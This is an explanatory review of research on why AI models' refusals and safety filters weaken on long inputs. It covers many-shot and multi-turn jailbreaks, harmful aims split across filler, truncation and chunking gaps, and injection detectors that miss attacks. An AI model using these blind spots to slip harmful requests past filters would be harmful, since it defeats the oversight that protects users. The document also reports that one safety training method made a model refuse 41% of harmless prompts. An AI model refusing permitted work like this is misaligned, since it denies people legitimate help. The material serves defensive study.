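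A model might give a safe response because it failed to put the pieces together, so Fu and colleagues repeated the test with harmless aims. GPT-oss-20b worked out at least 95% of them at every length. With 64,000 tokens of filler and the hardest kind of split, it worked out all the harmless aims but responded safely to only 40% of the harmful ones. It could evidently do the reasoning at that length but usually failed to refuse the harmful aims it had inferred.

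More reasoning before the answer made responses safer, especially in long inputs. Raising GPT-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its safe responses from 72% to 92% without filler and from 12% to 63% at 64,000 tokens. In the smaller model's written reasoning at 16,000 tokens, the most common failure at low effort was to piece together the aim without recognising it as harmful. This happened in 73% of cases, compared with 13% at high effort.

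One method of extra safety training raised a small model's rate of safe responses from 34% to 82% when it had to infer the user's aim, but the model then refused 41% of harmless prompts in a separate test, up from 1.6%.

### A persistent user

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how three open models respond when a user keeps pursuing a harmful request, either for specialised medical advice or for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user, and a safety filter, Llama Guard 4, judged each reply.

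In the short test, both sides wrote two alternatives at every turn, and Salmani and Lewis scored all the resulting branches up to the sixth reply. In the long test, they followed 2,500 conversations for each model and request up to the fifty-first reply. They report length in turns rather than tokens.

| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
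| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These declines are steep, but, as Salmani and Lewis say, they don't show that length is the cause. As a conversation grows, the user also makes more attempts, and the model's earlier concessions stay in the input and may encourage further ones. The filter may also judge a reply more harshly after a hostile conversation. In every row, at least two thirds of the total decline happened by the sixth reply, when the input was still fairly short. Making the same request once, after a hundred turns of harmless conversation, would be a cleaner test of length.

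In the later part of the long conversations, the filter rated more of the user's messages as safe, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the latest message isn't the only influence on the reply, although a message that looks harmless may still pursue the harmful aim indirectly.

GPT-OSS-20B also did well in Dai and Patel's tests, where up to 128 invented examples barely affected it. The comparison is rough because the requests and judges differed, but it suggests that a model can learn to ignore a fabricated history and still give in to a user who responds to its replies.

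### Does it matter where the request is?

Shah and colleagues placed a harmful request at different positions in a 20,000-token input. On both Llama and Qwen, the request succeeded most often at the start. On Llama, its success rate fell steadily as it moved towards the end. Qwen's responses were least harmful when the request was a quarter to halfway through, but Qwen also refused least often there, so it had probably missed the request. A browser agent built on GPT-4o was also easier to jailbreak when the request came first.

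Injected instructions tended to work as well or better when placed later in a document. Both patterns could come from a bias towards nearby text. A harmful request just before the answer would strongly affect whether the model refuses, and an injected instruction there would strongly affect what it does. Dai and Patel's results fit this explanation, because harmful examples raised compliance most when they came last. In the three models that the examples affected, compliance was 13 to 35 points higher when they came last than when they came first.

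Shah and colleagues suggest in one place that models attend more to a request at the start of the input, and in another that models give more weight to nearby tokens. These two explanations don't fit together well. They also suggest, more convincingly, that the refusal in safety training usually comes right after the harmful request, so models get little training in refusing a request that is thousands of tokens back.

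Models can also be worse at carrying out a request at the start of the input. In Hadeliya and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, random padding after the task reduced performance faster than the same padding before it. According to Fu and colleagues, position seems to matter little when the request is split into pieces.

### Which claims hold up?

The best-supported claim is that many harmful examples make a model more likely to comply. This held for most of the models in these studies, but GPT-OSS-20B is a clear exception, and the results for Mistral-7B conflict. Anil and colleagues found that about 128 examples were enough to make Mistral-7B give harmful answers in a personality test, whereas Shah and colleagues found that many-shot examples made it less likely to carry out harmful requests. The broader claim that any long input weakens refusals doesn't hold in general.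 Gemini 3 Flash became much less safe even when the request was stated outright, but most of the models that Fu and colleagues tested hardly changed at up to 64,000 tokens. The type of filler, the number of attempts and whether the model has to infer the aim often matter more than length.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also describes Astra as safer when the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request, which is the weakness that Fu and colleagues measured in older models. Anthropic found that in conversations of several turns, Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5.1 about as well as Mythos 5. These results compare one model with another, so they don't show how refusals change with input length.

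In these studies, the only direct evidence for inputs close to a million tokens comes from GPT-4.1-nano, a small model tested on random tokens at a length of 800,000. Its poor performance at that length limited the harm it could do. Newer models handle very long inputs much better, so if their refusals weaken at that length, they are more likely to be able to complete the harmful task.

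## Why do safety filters miss harmful text in long inputs?

Most safety filters are themselves language models, and they also perform worse on long inputs. In *LongGuard*, the August 2026 study that tested this most thoroughly, filters caught about three quarters of harmful passages in inputs of 256 words and about a quarter in inputs of 32,768 words. The harmless text around the passage caused most of this drop, rather than length itself.

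### From two scores to a verdict

Meta made Llama Guard, an early filter of this type, by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts and responses that its own staff had labelled (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). The filter receives a list of forbidden categories, the conversation to classify, and an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe".

Each of these words is a single token. After reading the input, the filter scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one, and the verdict depends on whether "unsafe" or "safe" scores higher. Researchers call the last token of the input, where the filter computes these scores, the decision token. If the two scores are $z_u$ and $z_s$, the probability of "unsafe", leaving aside all other tokens, is

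$$p = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_u - z_s)}}$$

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) uses the same formula in its tests, with "Yes" and "No" as the two words. The difference $z_u - z_s$ is the margin. A margin of 2 gives a probability of 88%, a margin of 0 gives 50%, and a margin of −2 gives 12%. A filter that picks the higher-scoring word flags an input whenever the margin is above zero.

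However long the input is, the filter's verdict depends only on these two scores. The decision token gathers information from the rest of the input by attention, so softmax dilution affects it too. Developers also train filters on short texts. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and Google trained ShieldGemma on sequences of at most about 8,000.

### Harmful passages in Wikipedia text

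*LongGuard* took about 15,200 labelled passages, some harmful and some harmless, from 17 safety benchmarks and inserted each at one of five positions in filler text from English Wikipedia. The resulting inputs came in eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. Each passage appeared once in random filler and once in filler on a similar topic.

They tested 13 filters in 15 configurations. The two extra configurations come from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard filters, which can also label text "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains that strict mode counts this label as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe.

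| Filter | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | False alarms, 256 words | False alarms, 32,768 words | Unreadable answers, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 69% | 19% | 20% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 50% | 33% | 22% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 88% | 80% | 33% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose | 57% | 39% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
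| LlamaGuard4-12B | 56% | 9% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 0.3% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 7% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 78% | 37% | 17% | 14% | 46% | 36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 16% | 43% | 40% |
| Average of all 15 | 73% | 44% | 23% | 13% | 12% | 6% |

Unsafe recall fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of harmless inputs that the filters passed barely changed. (The paper's text reports a 1.3-point fall in this share, but the figures in its table give a 1.3-point rise.) The decline in unsafe recall was not strictly monotonic, although the paper describes it that way. NemotronGuardV2's recall, for example, rose from 17% at 4,096 words to 25% at 32,768.

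Size doesn't explain the ranking. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, the largest of the 13, held up best, but the second largest, LlamaGuard4-12B, was among the worst. PolyGuard came second with only 7 billion parameters.

A filter can also fail by writing something that doesn't count as a verdict. The researchers scored such an answer as a miss on a harmful input and a false alarm on a harmless one. These answers probably account for most of the false alarms from WildGuard and NemotronGuardV3 at 32,768 words, but not for all of their misses. WildGuard gave a readable answer about 60% of the time at that length, and on harmful inputs that answer was almost always "safe".

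The two Llama Guard filters, ShieldGemma, and PolyGuard nearly always gave readable answers, so their misses came from calling harmful text safe. A service can block an input when the filter gives no usable answer, but it has no reason to block one that the filter has called safe.

The steady false alarm rate may make the filters look more reliable than they are. Before the test, the researchers discarded every piece of Wikipedia text that any filter in a screening group had flagged, and that group came from the same 13 filters. Real documents of this length would contain unscreened medical, criminal and military material.

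### Is it the length or the harmless text?

A longer input in this test also contains a smaller proportion of harmful text. To separate the effect of length from the effect of dilution, the researchers made a second set of inputs of increasing length, in which they repeated the harmful passage until it filled the whole input.

When harmless filler surrounded a harmful passage, unsafe recall fell from 76% to 25% as inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words. When copies of the passage replaced the filler, recall fell from 85% to 68%, so the replacement prevented about two thirds of the decline. (These averages cover the 13 filters with Qwen3Guard in strict mode only, so they differ slightly from the table.) The researchers attribute the remaining decline to effects of length, such as inputs that exceed a filter's context window. At three quarters of a word per token, 32,768 words is about 44,000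 tokens, more than the 32,000-token window of the Mistral model underlying WildGuard. But WildGuard's recall had already dropped to 14% at 4,096 words, well within that window.

Repetition is an imperfect control because it gives the filter hundreds of chances to detect the same passage. A long harmful text that made its point only once might be harder to catch. Harmless filler changes what the input as a whole is about, as well as absorbing attention. A filter trained to classify texts by their general character could pass an encyclopaedia article with one harmful paragraph even if it attended fully to that paragraph. The comparison shows that the proportion of harmful text matters a great deal, but not whether this is because of diluted attention, the change in overall content, or both.

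Filters also found harmful passages more often at the beginning or end of the input than in the middle, the same U-shaped pattern that Nelson Liu and colleagues found for question answering in 2023. When the input was a user's prompt, the gap between the edges and the middle grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384 words.

The filler's topic had a smaller effect. The filters' catch rate was 2 to 4 points higher in related filler than in random filler. This is surprising, because if dilution came only from competition for attention, text resembling the passage should do the most harm. The researchers suggest that related text keeps the filter sensitive to the subject. It might also make filters more likely to label any text unsafe, which would produce more false alarms on harmless passages in related filler.

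### From attention to the margin

In six of the filters, the researchers measured what share of the decision token's attention went to the harmful passage, to the filler, and to the filter's own instructions and formatting, averaged over all heads and layers. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the passage's share fell by a factor of between 3.0 and 5.1.

The fall was large, but smaller than the 128-fold drop expected if attention had simply followed the passage's share of the text as the input grew. The filters were therefore still picking out the passage to a considerable extent. When the passage was repeated instead of surrounded by filler, it received more attention at the longest length than at the shortest.

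The margin followed the same pattern. It shrank in all six filters when harmful text was placed in harmless filler, and in several of them it fell below zero for many harmful inputs, which changed the verdict to "safe". With repeated passages, the margin mostly stayed the same or grew slightly, so the 18-point fall in recall in that condition probably came mainly from the other seven filters.

Attention, margin and recall all fall as inputs grow, so they would be correlated even if none of them affected the others. To control for length, the researchers calculated partial correlations. For each of 48 combinations of filter and length, they removed the part of each measure that length predicts, then checked whether the remainders were still correlated.

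| Pair | Correlation | After removing the effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

This rules out length as the only reason for the correlations, but differences between filters could still explain them. For example, better training data might make PolyGuard both attend more to harmful passages and catch more of them, without either causing the other. The 48 points come from only six filters, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Margin and recall are also linked almost by definition, since the sign of the margin normally decides the verdict. The researchers say the result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove causation.

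### A few heads do much of the reading

A few specialised heads might still work well in long inputs even when average attention falls. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* that fewer than 5% of the attention heads in general language models are mainly responsible for retrieving the needle in needle tests, which they do by copying its tokens into the answer. When they disabled the 50 strongest of these retrieval heads, every model's score fell below 50%. Disabling 50 random heads did much less damage.

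*LongGuard* found similar heads in filters. In 256-word inputs, the 5% of heads that attended most to the harmful passage supplied 28% to 52% of all the attention it received. To find the most selective heads, the researchers compared each head's attention per token on the passage with its attention per token on the filler, then chose the 5% that ranked highest on average across the eight input lengths. Most of these heads are in the middle of the network or somewhat later.

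They also compared each filter with the general model it was built from. The heads ranked in a similar order in both, so safety training seems to have strengthened existing heads rather than created new ones. At 32,768 words, a filter's top heads gave the harmful passage between 3% and 15% of their attention on average, while a 100-word passage would make up only 0.3% of an input that long. Even these heads gave the passage less attention as the input grew, so the fall in the average didn't come only from the other heads.

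### What happened when the researchers intervened

Because correlations can't show whether dilution causes the misses, the researchers tested this by changing what the six filters received. In inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words, they hid all the filler, leaving only the harmful passage and the filter's instructions. Unsafe recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When the filters instead received an equal amount of random filler without the passage, they still answered "unsafe" 24.0% of the time.

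The second figure shows that shortening the input doesn't help if the harmful passage is gone. It also suggests that some of the original 47.8% weren't real detections, because the filters flagged a quarter of the inputs with nothing harmful in view. (The 47.8% is itself higher than the main results for these filters and lengths would give. Perhaps the researchers read these verdicts from the scores instead of the written answers.)

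In the other intervention, the researchers multiplied the decision token's attention to the passage in the selective heads by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaled each head's weights to sum to 1 again. In a head that gives the passage 10% of its attention, multiplying by 8 raises this to 47% after rescaling.

| Boost | Change in unsafe recall, selective heads |
|---|---|
| 2 times | +1.5 points |
| 4 times | +3.8 points |
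| 8 times | +6.4 points |

The same boosts in randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. So attention in the selective heads affects the verdict, and increasing it helps in all six filters, but the effect is small. An eightfold boost recovered less than a third as much as hiding the filler did, even though the boost was larger than the average loss of attention the researchers had measured.

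Much of the filler's effect may occur outside the boosted heads. Information about the passage can also reach the decision token through other heads or through tokens in between, and the boost changes neither route. Hiding the filler also removes its effect on the apparent topic of the input. Unlike Wu and colleagues, the researchers don't report what happens when they switch off the selective heads, so it's unclear how much the filters depend on those heads.

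I think the strongest conclusion is that harmless text around a harmful passage causes filters to miss it. A weaker conclusion is that dilution of attention contributes to this, and the weakest is that attention in a small set of heads explains part of that contribution.

### Other fillers and other tests

The results so far come from passages inserted into Wikipedia text. *LongGuard* repeated the test on the same six filters with 800 passages and three other kinds of filler.

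| Filler | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Real chats with AI models | 69% | 27% |
| Program code | 84% | 49% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 72% | 39% |

The decline therefore also occurs outside English encyclopaedia articles. But these inputs are artificial, because the harmful passage is unrelated to the surrounding text. In a real conversation or report, the harm may be spread over many pages or depend on what came earlier.

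Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, found a similar decline with a different task. They gave three small general-purpose models numbered lists, mostly 600 to 6,000 tokens long, of social media posts and comments and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. Recall fell as the lists grew. When given a list, the models came closer to the true number of harmful sentences than when they judged sentences one at a time, but they often picked the wrong ones.

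At first sight, *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) is evidence against blaming input length. The researchers added harmless Wikipedia documents to 6,795 harmful queries, as a search-based assistant would, and checked whether five filters changed their verdicts. With five documents, the verdict changed in 11% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Adding one document caused most of the changes and going up to ten caused few more, so the researchers conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause.

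That fits the comparison with repeated passages, which also found length to be the smaller factor. It fits less well with the steady decline seen with harmless filler, since ten documents dilute a query far more than one. One possible reason is that a query in a standard search template remains recognisable as the text to judge. However, as the number of documents rose from one to ten, the share of changed verdicts that were errors rose from 55% to 95% for Llama Guard 4 and from 50% to 75% for Llama Guard 3.

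A safety filter can fail badly on inputs of unfamiliar length, even when the harmful content is not a short passage diluted by other text. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a filter that compares a model's internal state at the last token with its states for 100 labelled examples. He measured the chance that a harmful input scores higher than a harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. This fell from 0.74 for inputs of up to 256 tokens to 0.55 for inputs of more than 1,000, even though signs of the harmful topic ran throughout the long inputs. Adding a set of longer labelled examples for long inputs raised it to 0.72, and also reading the internal state at every 256th token raised it to 0.83.

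### Close to a million tokens

The longest *LongGuard* inputs are about 43,000 tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) created prompts of up to about a million tokens by adding whole code repositories to requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested three Gemini models as filters, along with probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal states of the model they protect.

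| Filter | Unsafe recall, under 10,000 tokens | Unsafe recall, very long inputs | False alarms, very long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 86% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Probe with attention weights | 90% | 12% | 0% |
| The same design, trained on long inputs | 91% | 99% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 89% | 45% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 94% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 87% | 0.2% |

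The averaging probe misses harmful text in long inputs because the other tokens dilute it. If 100 tokens out of 900,000 look harmful, the average hardly changes. The probe with attention weights, which uses softmax, did little better, but the same design recovered completely when trained on long inputs. Softmax therefore doesn't make the failure inevitable, at least for a probe. Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, which helps explain why filter developers don't routinely do it.

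The two stronger Gemini models did no worse on the very long inputs. This is the best evidence that a filter can work at close to a million tokens, although the test was fairly easy. The harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository, never in the middle of a file. A request for help with an attack may also stand out among ordinary code. The short and long inputs used different sets of attacks, so the small gains mean little.

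Running a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro over every long input is expensive. Most of the 13 smaller filters can't process a million tokens at once, so an input that long has to be split into pieces for them to check.

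## What does a filter miss when it reads a long input in pieces?

Splitting an input reduces dilution inside a filter, because a harmful passage makes up more of a short piece than of a whole document. But the filter can't judge anything that depends on text in different pieces, and every extra piece is another chance of a false alarm. A million-token input can have hundreds or thousands of pieces, so even a very low false alarm rate per piece becomes a serious problem.

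### Why filters have small windows

A filter usually has to check every request before the main model starts to answer, so developers keep it small and fast. Some filters also run on devices such as robots, as Na (2026) points out in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*. Na found that filters were no more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and that a 395-million-parameter filter that gave only the verdict needed about 100 times less computation. Na cautions that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. They also consist almost entirely of short texts, so a small filter can score well without reading a long one.

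Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model card for a small model that detects prompt injections and jailbreaks, lists the model's context window as 512 tokens, about a page of text. Meta's developer guide, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, gives the same limit. Both recommend splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel.

Commercial filtering services also limit input length. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, a 2024 preview page, the service accepted up to 10,000 characters per call, or about 2,500 tokens, and returned an error for anything longer. LiteLLM is a program that routes requests to AI services, and its *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* page describes splitting long prompts to stay within the same limit.

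Google's limit for injection detection is unclear because its documentation gives different figures. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* listed 2,000 tokens in 2025. In 2026, one Google Cloud page lists 65,536 tokens and another lists 10,000. Even the largest of these figures is about a fifteenth of a million-token window.

If a service returns an error when an input is too long, the developer at least knows that the check didn't happen. In 2025, Google's service returned no error and became less accurate. It also skips files larger than 4 MB. At Google's estimate of four characters per token, 4 MB is about a million tokens of plain English, so the service would not check a file slightly larger than the largest common context window.

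### Truncation, chunks and overlapping windows

The simplest way to fit a long input into a small filter is truncation, where the filter reads one part and ignores the rest. An attacker who can influence where the hostile text appears may be able to keep it in the part the filter ignores.

Ronchetti tested a filter in which one half reads only the first 256 tokens of its input. In a task that required checking an answer against a source passage, the passage came first, so truncation removed the question and answer from 61–66% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens long, and from every input over 1,000 tokens.

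Truncation did little harm in one test on harmful prompts, where the first, middle and last 256 tokens were about equally informative. Truncation can therefore look safe on a benchmark of uniformly harmful texts but cause a filter to miss a single harmful paragraph in a long document.

Chunking lets the filter read every part of the input, but the filter can miss a passage that is split between two chunks. If a 100-token passage falls at a random place in a text divided into 512-token chunks, there is a 19% chance that a boundary splits it. With 4,096-token chunks, the chance is about 2%. The filter may still recognise a split passage from one of its parts, but it never reads the whole passage at once.

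Overlapping windows solve the boundary problem for short passages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter that uses them, released in July by the company Astroware, with versions of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. In the report's example for long inputs, each window is 4,096 tokens long and starts 2,048 tokens after the previous one. The filter classifies each window separately and flags the whole input if any window is unsafe.

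If the input has $N$ tokens, the window has $W$ and each step covers $S$, the number of windows is

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{N - W}{S} \right\rceil + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. An input of 10,000 tokens needs 4 windows, and an input of a million needs 488. Any passage of up to about 2,000 tokens fits completely inside at least one window, wherever it starts. The price is that the filter reads nearly every token twice.

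Reading a million tokens twice in short windows can take less computation than reading them once as a single input. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. The 488 windows need about 120 times fewer comparisons than one pass over the whole input, although the rest of the computation doubles.

However, a 4,096-token window may be too large for this filter, because Astroware trained both versions on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens. Other filters caught far fewer harmful passages at 4,096 words than at 256, and a 4,096-token window holds about 3,000 words. The scores in *HaloGuard 1.0* come from seven benchmarks of individual prompts, so they don't show how well the windows work. Smaller windows would be closer in length to the training inputs, but the filter would need more of them to cover a long input.

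Harm spread across several pieces can also look harmless in each piece. *HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges this problem but credits the overlapping windows with catching distributed attacks. Overlap can help only when enough of the harm falls within one window, because the rule for flagging an input never combines evidence from two windows.

The same limit applies to ordinary tasks. To tell whether an answer contradicts a passage, a filter needs both in the same input. Part of Ronchetti's filter performed close to chance on this task even when he removed the truncation. It did no better on short inputs that fit completely, so the result isn't evidence against chunking.

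### How false alarms add up

Suppose a filter has a false alarm rate of $f$ on each harmless window, and its errors on different windows are independent. The chance that it flags a harmless input of $n$ windows is then

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

The table shows the result for three inputs. The first two are split into overlapping windows of 4,096 tokens, and the third into separate chunks of 512 tokens, the limit for Meta's detector. The last column gives the rate per window that would keep the total at 1%.

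| Input | Windows | Flagged if f = 1% | Flagged if f = 0.1% | Flagged if f = 0.01% | Rate needed for a 1% total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 4 | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.04% | 2,500 in a million |
| 1 million tokens | 488 | 99% | 39% | 5% | 21 in a million |
| 1 million tokens, 512-token chunks | 1,954 | Nearly 100% | 86% | 18% | 5 in a million |

A false alarm rate of 0.1% would be excellent for a filter that checks single prompts. The same filter would flag 39% of harmless million-token inputs if it read them in the larger windows, and 86% if it read them in the smaller chunks.

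Published false-alarm rates are well above 0.1%. Meta reports that its 86-million-parameter detector catches 97.5% of jailbreaks at a threshold that falsely flags 1% of harmless prompts. On a harmless input split into 1,954 chunks, that threshold would produce about 20 false alarms. A stricter threshold would produce fewer but also catch fewer jailbreaks, and Meta's figures don't cover false-alarm rates anywhere near 5 in a million.

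The smaller HaloGuard model flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts on average across its seven benchmarks. At that rate, it would flag 16% of harmless 10,000-token inputs and essentially every million-token one. The rate was much higher on a separate multilingual benchmark, where, according to *HaloGuard 1.0*, the same model flagged 22% of harmless English prompts and 69% of those in Indic languages. Safety benchmarks contain many harmless prompts about dangerous subjects, so the rate on ordinary text is probably lower, but it would have to be about 2,000 times lower than 4.3% to reach 21 in a million.

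Even checking that a filter meets such a target takes a lot of text. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 5 in a million, a developer would have to run the filter on about 600,000 harmless chunks without a false alarm. At 512 tokens each, that is about 300 million tokens. The text would also have to resemble what customers submit.

The independence assumption makes the totals too high. Windows from the same input tend to share a subject and a style, and overlapping windows share half their text, so false alarms cluster in certain inputs, such as a criminology textbook. The average number of false alarms per input stays the same, but they affect fewer inputs. If all the windows of an input always got the same verdict, the total would equal the rate for one window.

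Filters that read an input in pieces raise more false alarms as the number of pieces grows. *LongGuard* tested six filters on inputs cut into 64-word chunks and found an average false-alarm rate of 22% with 4 chunks, 44% with 64 and 75% with 512, even though the researchers had screened the filler text beforehand. The extra risk per added chunk fell from about 1% at the start to about 0.15% at the end, whereas it would stay constant if errors were independent and occurred at a fixed rate. Part of this drop comes from averaging, because the most sensitive filters had already flagged most inputs.

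### Chunking for harmful passages

Despite the false alarms, chunking considerably improved the filters' overall scores in *LongGuard*. The researchers first ran the filter on the whole input and kept any "unsafe" verdict. Otherwise, they split the input into separate chunks of 64 to 512 words and flagged it if the filter found any chunk unsafe. They used whichever chunk size had worked best for that filter at that input length, or left the input whole if splitting hadn't helped.

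The filters were scored by F1, which combines unsafe recall (the share of unsafe inputs that are flagged) with precision (the share of flagged inputs that are unsafe). F1 is high only when both are high. Chunking raised the average F1 for the six filters from 65 to 82. At 32,768 words, it raised F1 from 40 to 79. A single fixed chunk size did nearly as well as an adjusted one, so most of the gain came from chunking itself. The gain varied widely between filters. NemotronGuardV3 rose from 54 to 83, while PolyGuard, which already handled long inputs fairly well, rose only from 81 to 83.

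The average false alarm rate rose from 17% to 29%. F1 barely registers this kind of cost, as the results for fixed chunk sizes at 32,768 words show:

| Chunk size | Chunks | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 words | 512 | 75% | 76 |
| 128 words | 256 | 58% | 77 |
| 256 words | 128 | 45% | 78 |
| 512 words | 64 | 35% | 78 |

The smallest chunks caused more than twice as many false alarms as the largest, but their F1 score was only about 2 points lower because 58% of the benchmark's inputs were harmful, leaving relatively few harmless ones to flag by mistake. Harmful inputs are much rarer in most real services. If one input in a thousand is harmful, a filter with a 29% false alarm rate will flag about 290 harmless inputs for every harmful one it receives. Having people review that many long documents would be impractical, and blocking them all would make the service nearly useless.

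Chunking also helped the filters catch more attacks in two sets from earlier research. They flagged 100% of many-shot jailbreaks, up from 74%, and 81% of harmful requests padded with long harmless filler, up from 65%. But neither set contains harmless inputs, so these results don't measure how many false alarms chunking added.

With chunking, the false alarm rate rose from 26% to 32% on one set of long model outputs and fell from 25% to 24% on another, both of which include harmless texts. The fall is surprising because chunking can't overturn an "unsafe" verdict on the whole input. It probably happened because some filters gave unreadable answers to whole inputs, which count as errors, but readable answers to the chunks.

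### Injection detectors on long documents

The results were much worse when Liu and colleagues tested nine prompt injection detectors on their long-document benchmark, LongPIBench. They gave each detector clean documents and documents containing the false message from an authority. The table shows the range of results across the four tasks for the generated documents.

| Detector | False alarms | Missed injections |
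|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT-based | 100% | 0% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| DeBERTa-based | 0% | 100% |
| Embedding-based | 0% | 100% |

Four of the nine filters gave every document the same verdict, so their output could not show whether an injection was present. DataSentinel did nearly the same on papers and CVs. PIShield had the best result on a single task, code review, where it raised no false alarms and missed 13% of injections, but it missed 85% on emails. The pattern was similar on real documents.

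Truncation could explain some of the constant verdicts. Detectors built on DistilBERT and DeBERTa usually process at most 512 tokens. If a detector processes only the start of a paper and the injection comes later, its input is the same for the clean and attacked versions. Known-answer detection may fail for a different reason. It checks whether a model can still carry out a small secret task while reading the document, and a long harmless document might distract the model enough to cause a false alarm.

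Prompt Guard 2's false alarms are harder to explain. It flagged 75% of the harmless papers, although Meta measured its detection rate at a threshold that gave 1% false alarms. Even if it read a 10,000-token paper in 20 segments, a false-alarm rate of 1% per segment would lead it to flag only 18% of papers. Liu and colleagues may have used a looser threshold than Meta did, or research papers may resemble attacks more than Meta's harmless test prompts do.

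Liu and colleagues then split the documents into segments and flagged a document if the detector found an injection in any segment. With smaller segments, most detectors missed fewer injections but raised many more false alarms. No detector balanced the two kinds of error well at any segment size.

### Why do the two results differ?

In both studies, smaller pieces led to fewer misses and more false alarms. The studies differ on whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, partly because they measure it differently. Liu and colleagues report the two error rates separately, which makes it clear how bad a 75% false alarm rate is. The same rate looks acceptable when the score is F1 and most of the inputs are harmful.

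The tasks also differ, because an injection is harder to tell from its surroundings than a passage about making a weapon is. A filter can recognise the weapon passage in a Wikipedia article about a village without any context from the article. But emails are full of requests, and code reviews are full of instructions to change things. Whether a sentence is an attack depends on who wrote it and for whom, and a 512-token segment may contain no sign of either.

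The detectors also differed in size and in their accuracy on short texts. All six filters in *LongGuard* are language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all worked reasonably well on short inputs. Several of the injection detectors are far smaller. Splitting can restore the accuracy a filter has on short texts, but it can't help a detector that flags harmless text of any length.

Tuning probably widened the gap further. *LongGuard* chose the chunk size for each filter and length on one part of its benchmark and tested it on another. The method also worked on other test sets, so the gain isn't just a product of this tuning. But a developer whose users submit contracts or medical records would have to repeat the tuning on those documents and measure false alarms.

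### Larger pieces, summaries and second passes

Larger pieces are the most direct way to reduce false alarms. With pieces of 65,536 tokens, the larger of Google's two limits for 2026, a filter would read a million tokens in 16 pieces. A false alarm rate of 0.1% per piece would flag 1.6% of harmless inputs of that length. But larger pieces also bring back dilution inside the filter. Each would hold about 49,000 words, and the average filter in *LongGuard* caught only about a quarter of the harmful passages in inputs of 32,768 words.

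Of these methods, only reading the whole input at once gives a filter the chance to connect distant passages directly. Two large Gemini models did this successfully with inputs close to a million tokens. It is expensive, because a filter with the same price per token as the main model would double the input bill. Splitting can be much cheaper. LiteLLM's example price for Microsoft's service is $0.38 per million characters, or about $1.50 per million tokens, which is about a fifth of Claude Fable 5.2's input price. A filter that reads the whole input can still reach the wrong verdict, because models often fail to refuse a scattered harmful aim even after working it out.

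As a possible compromise, a model could summarise each window and a filter could then read the summaries together. At 100 tokens each, summaries of the 488 windows would total nearly 49,000 tokens, still too long for most filters, so they would need summarising again. Each round can remove the detail that matters, which is why *HaloGuard 1.0* argues against the method. The summarising model also reads the hostile text, so an injection might influence what it leaves out.

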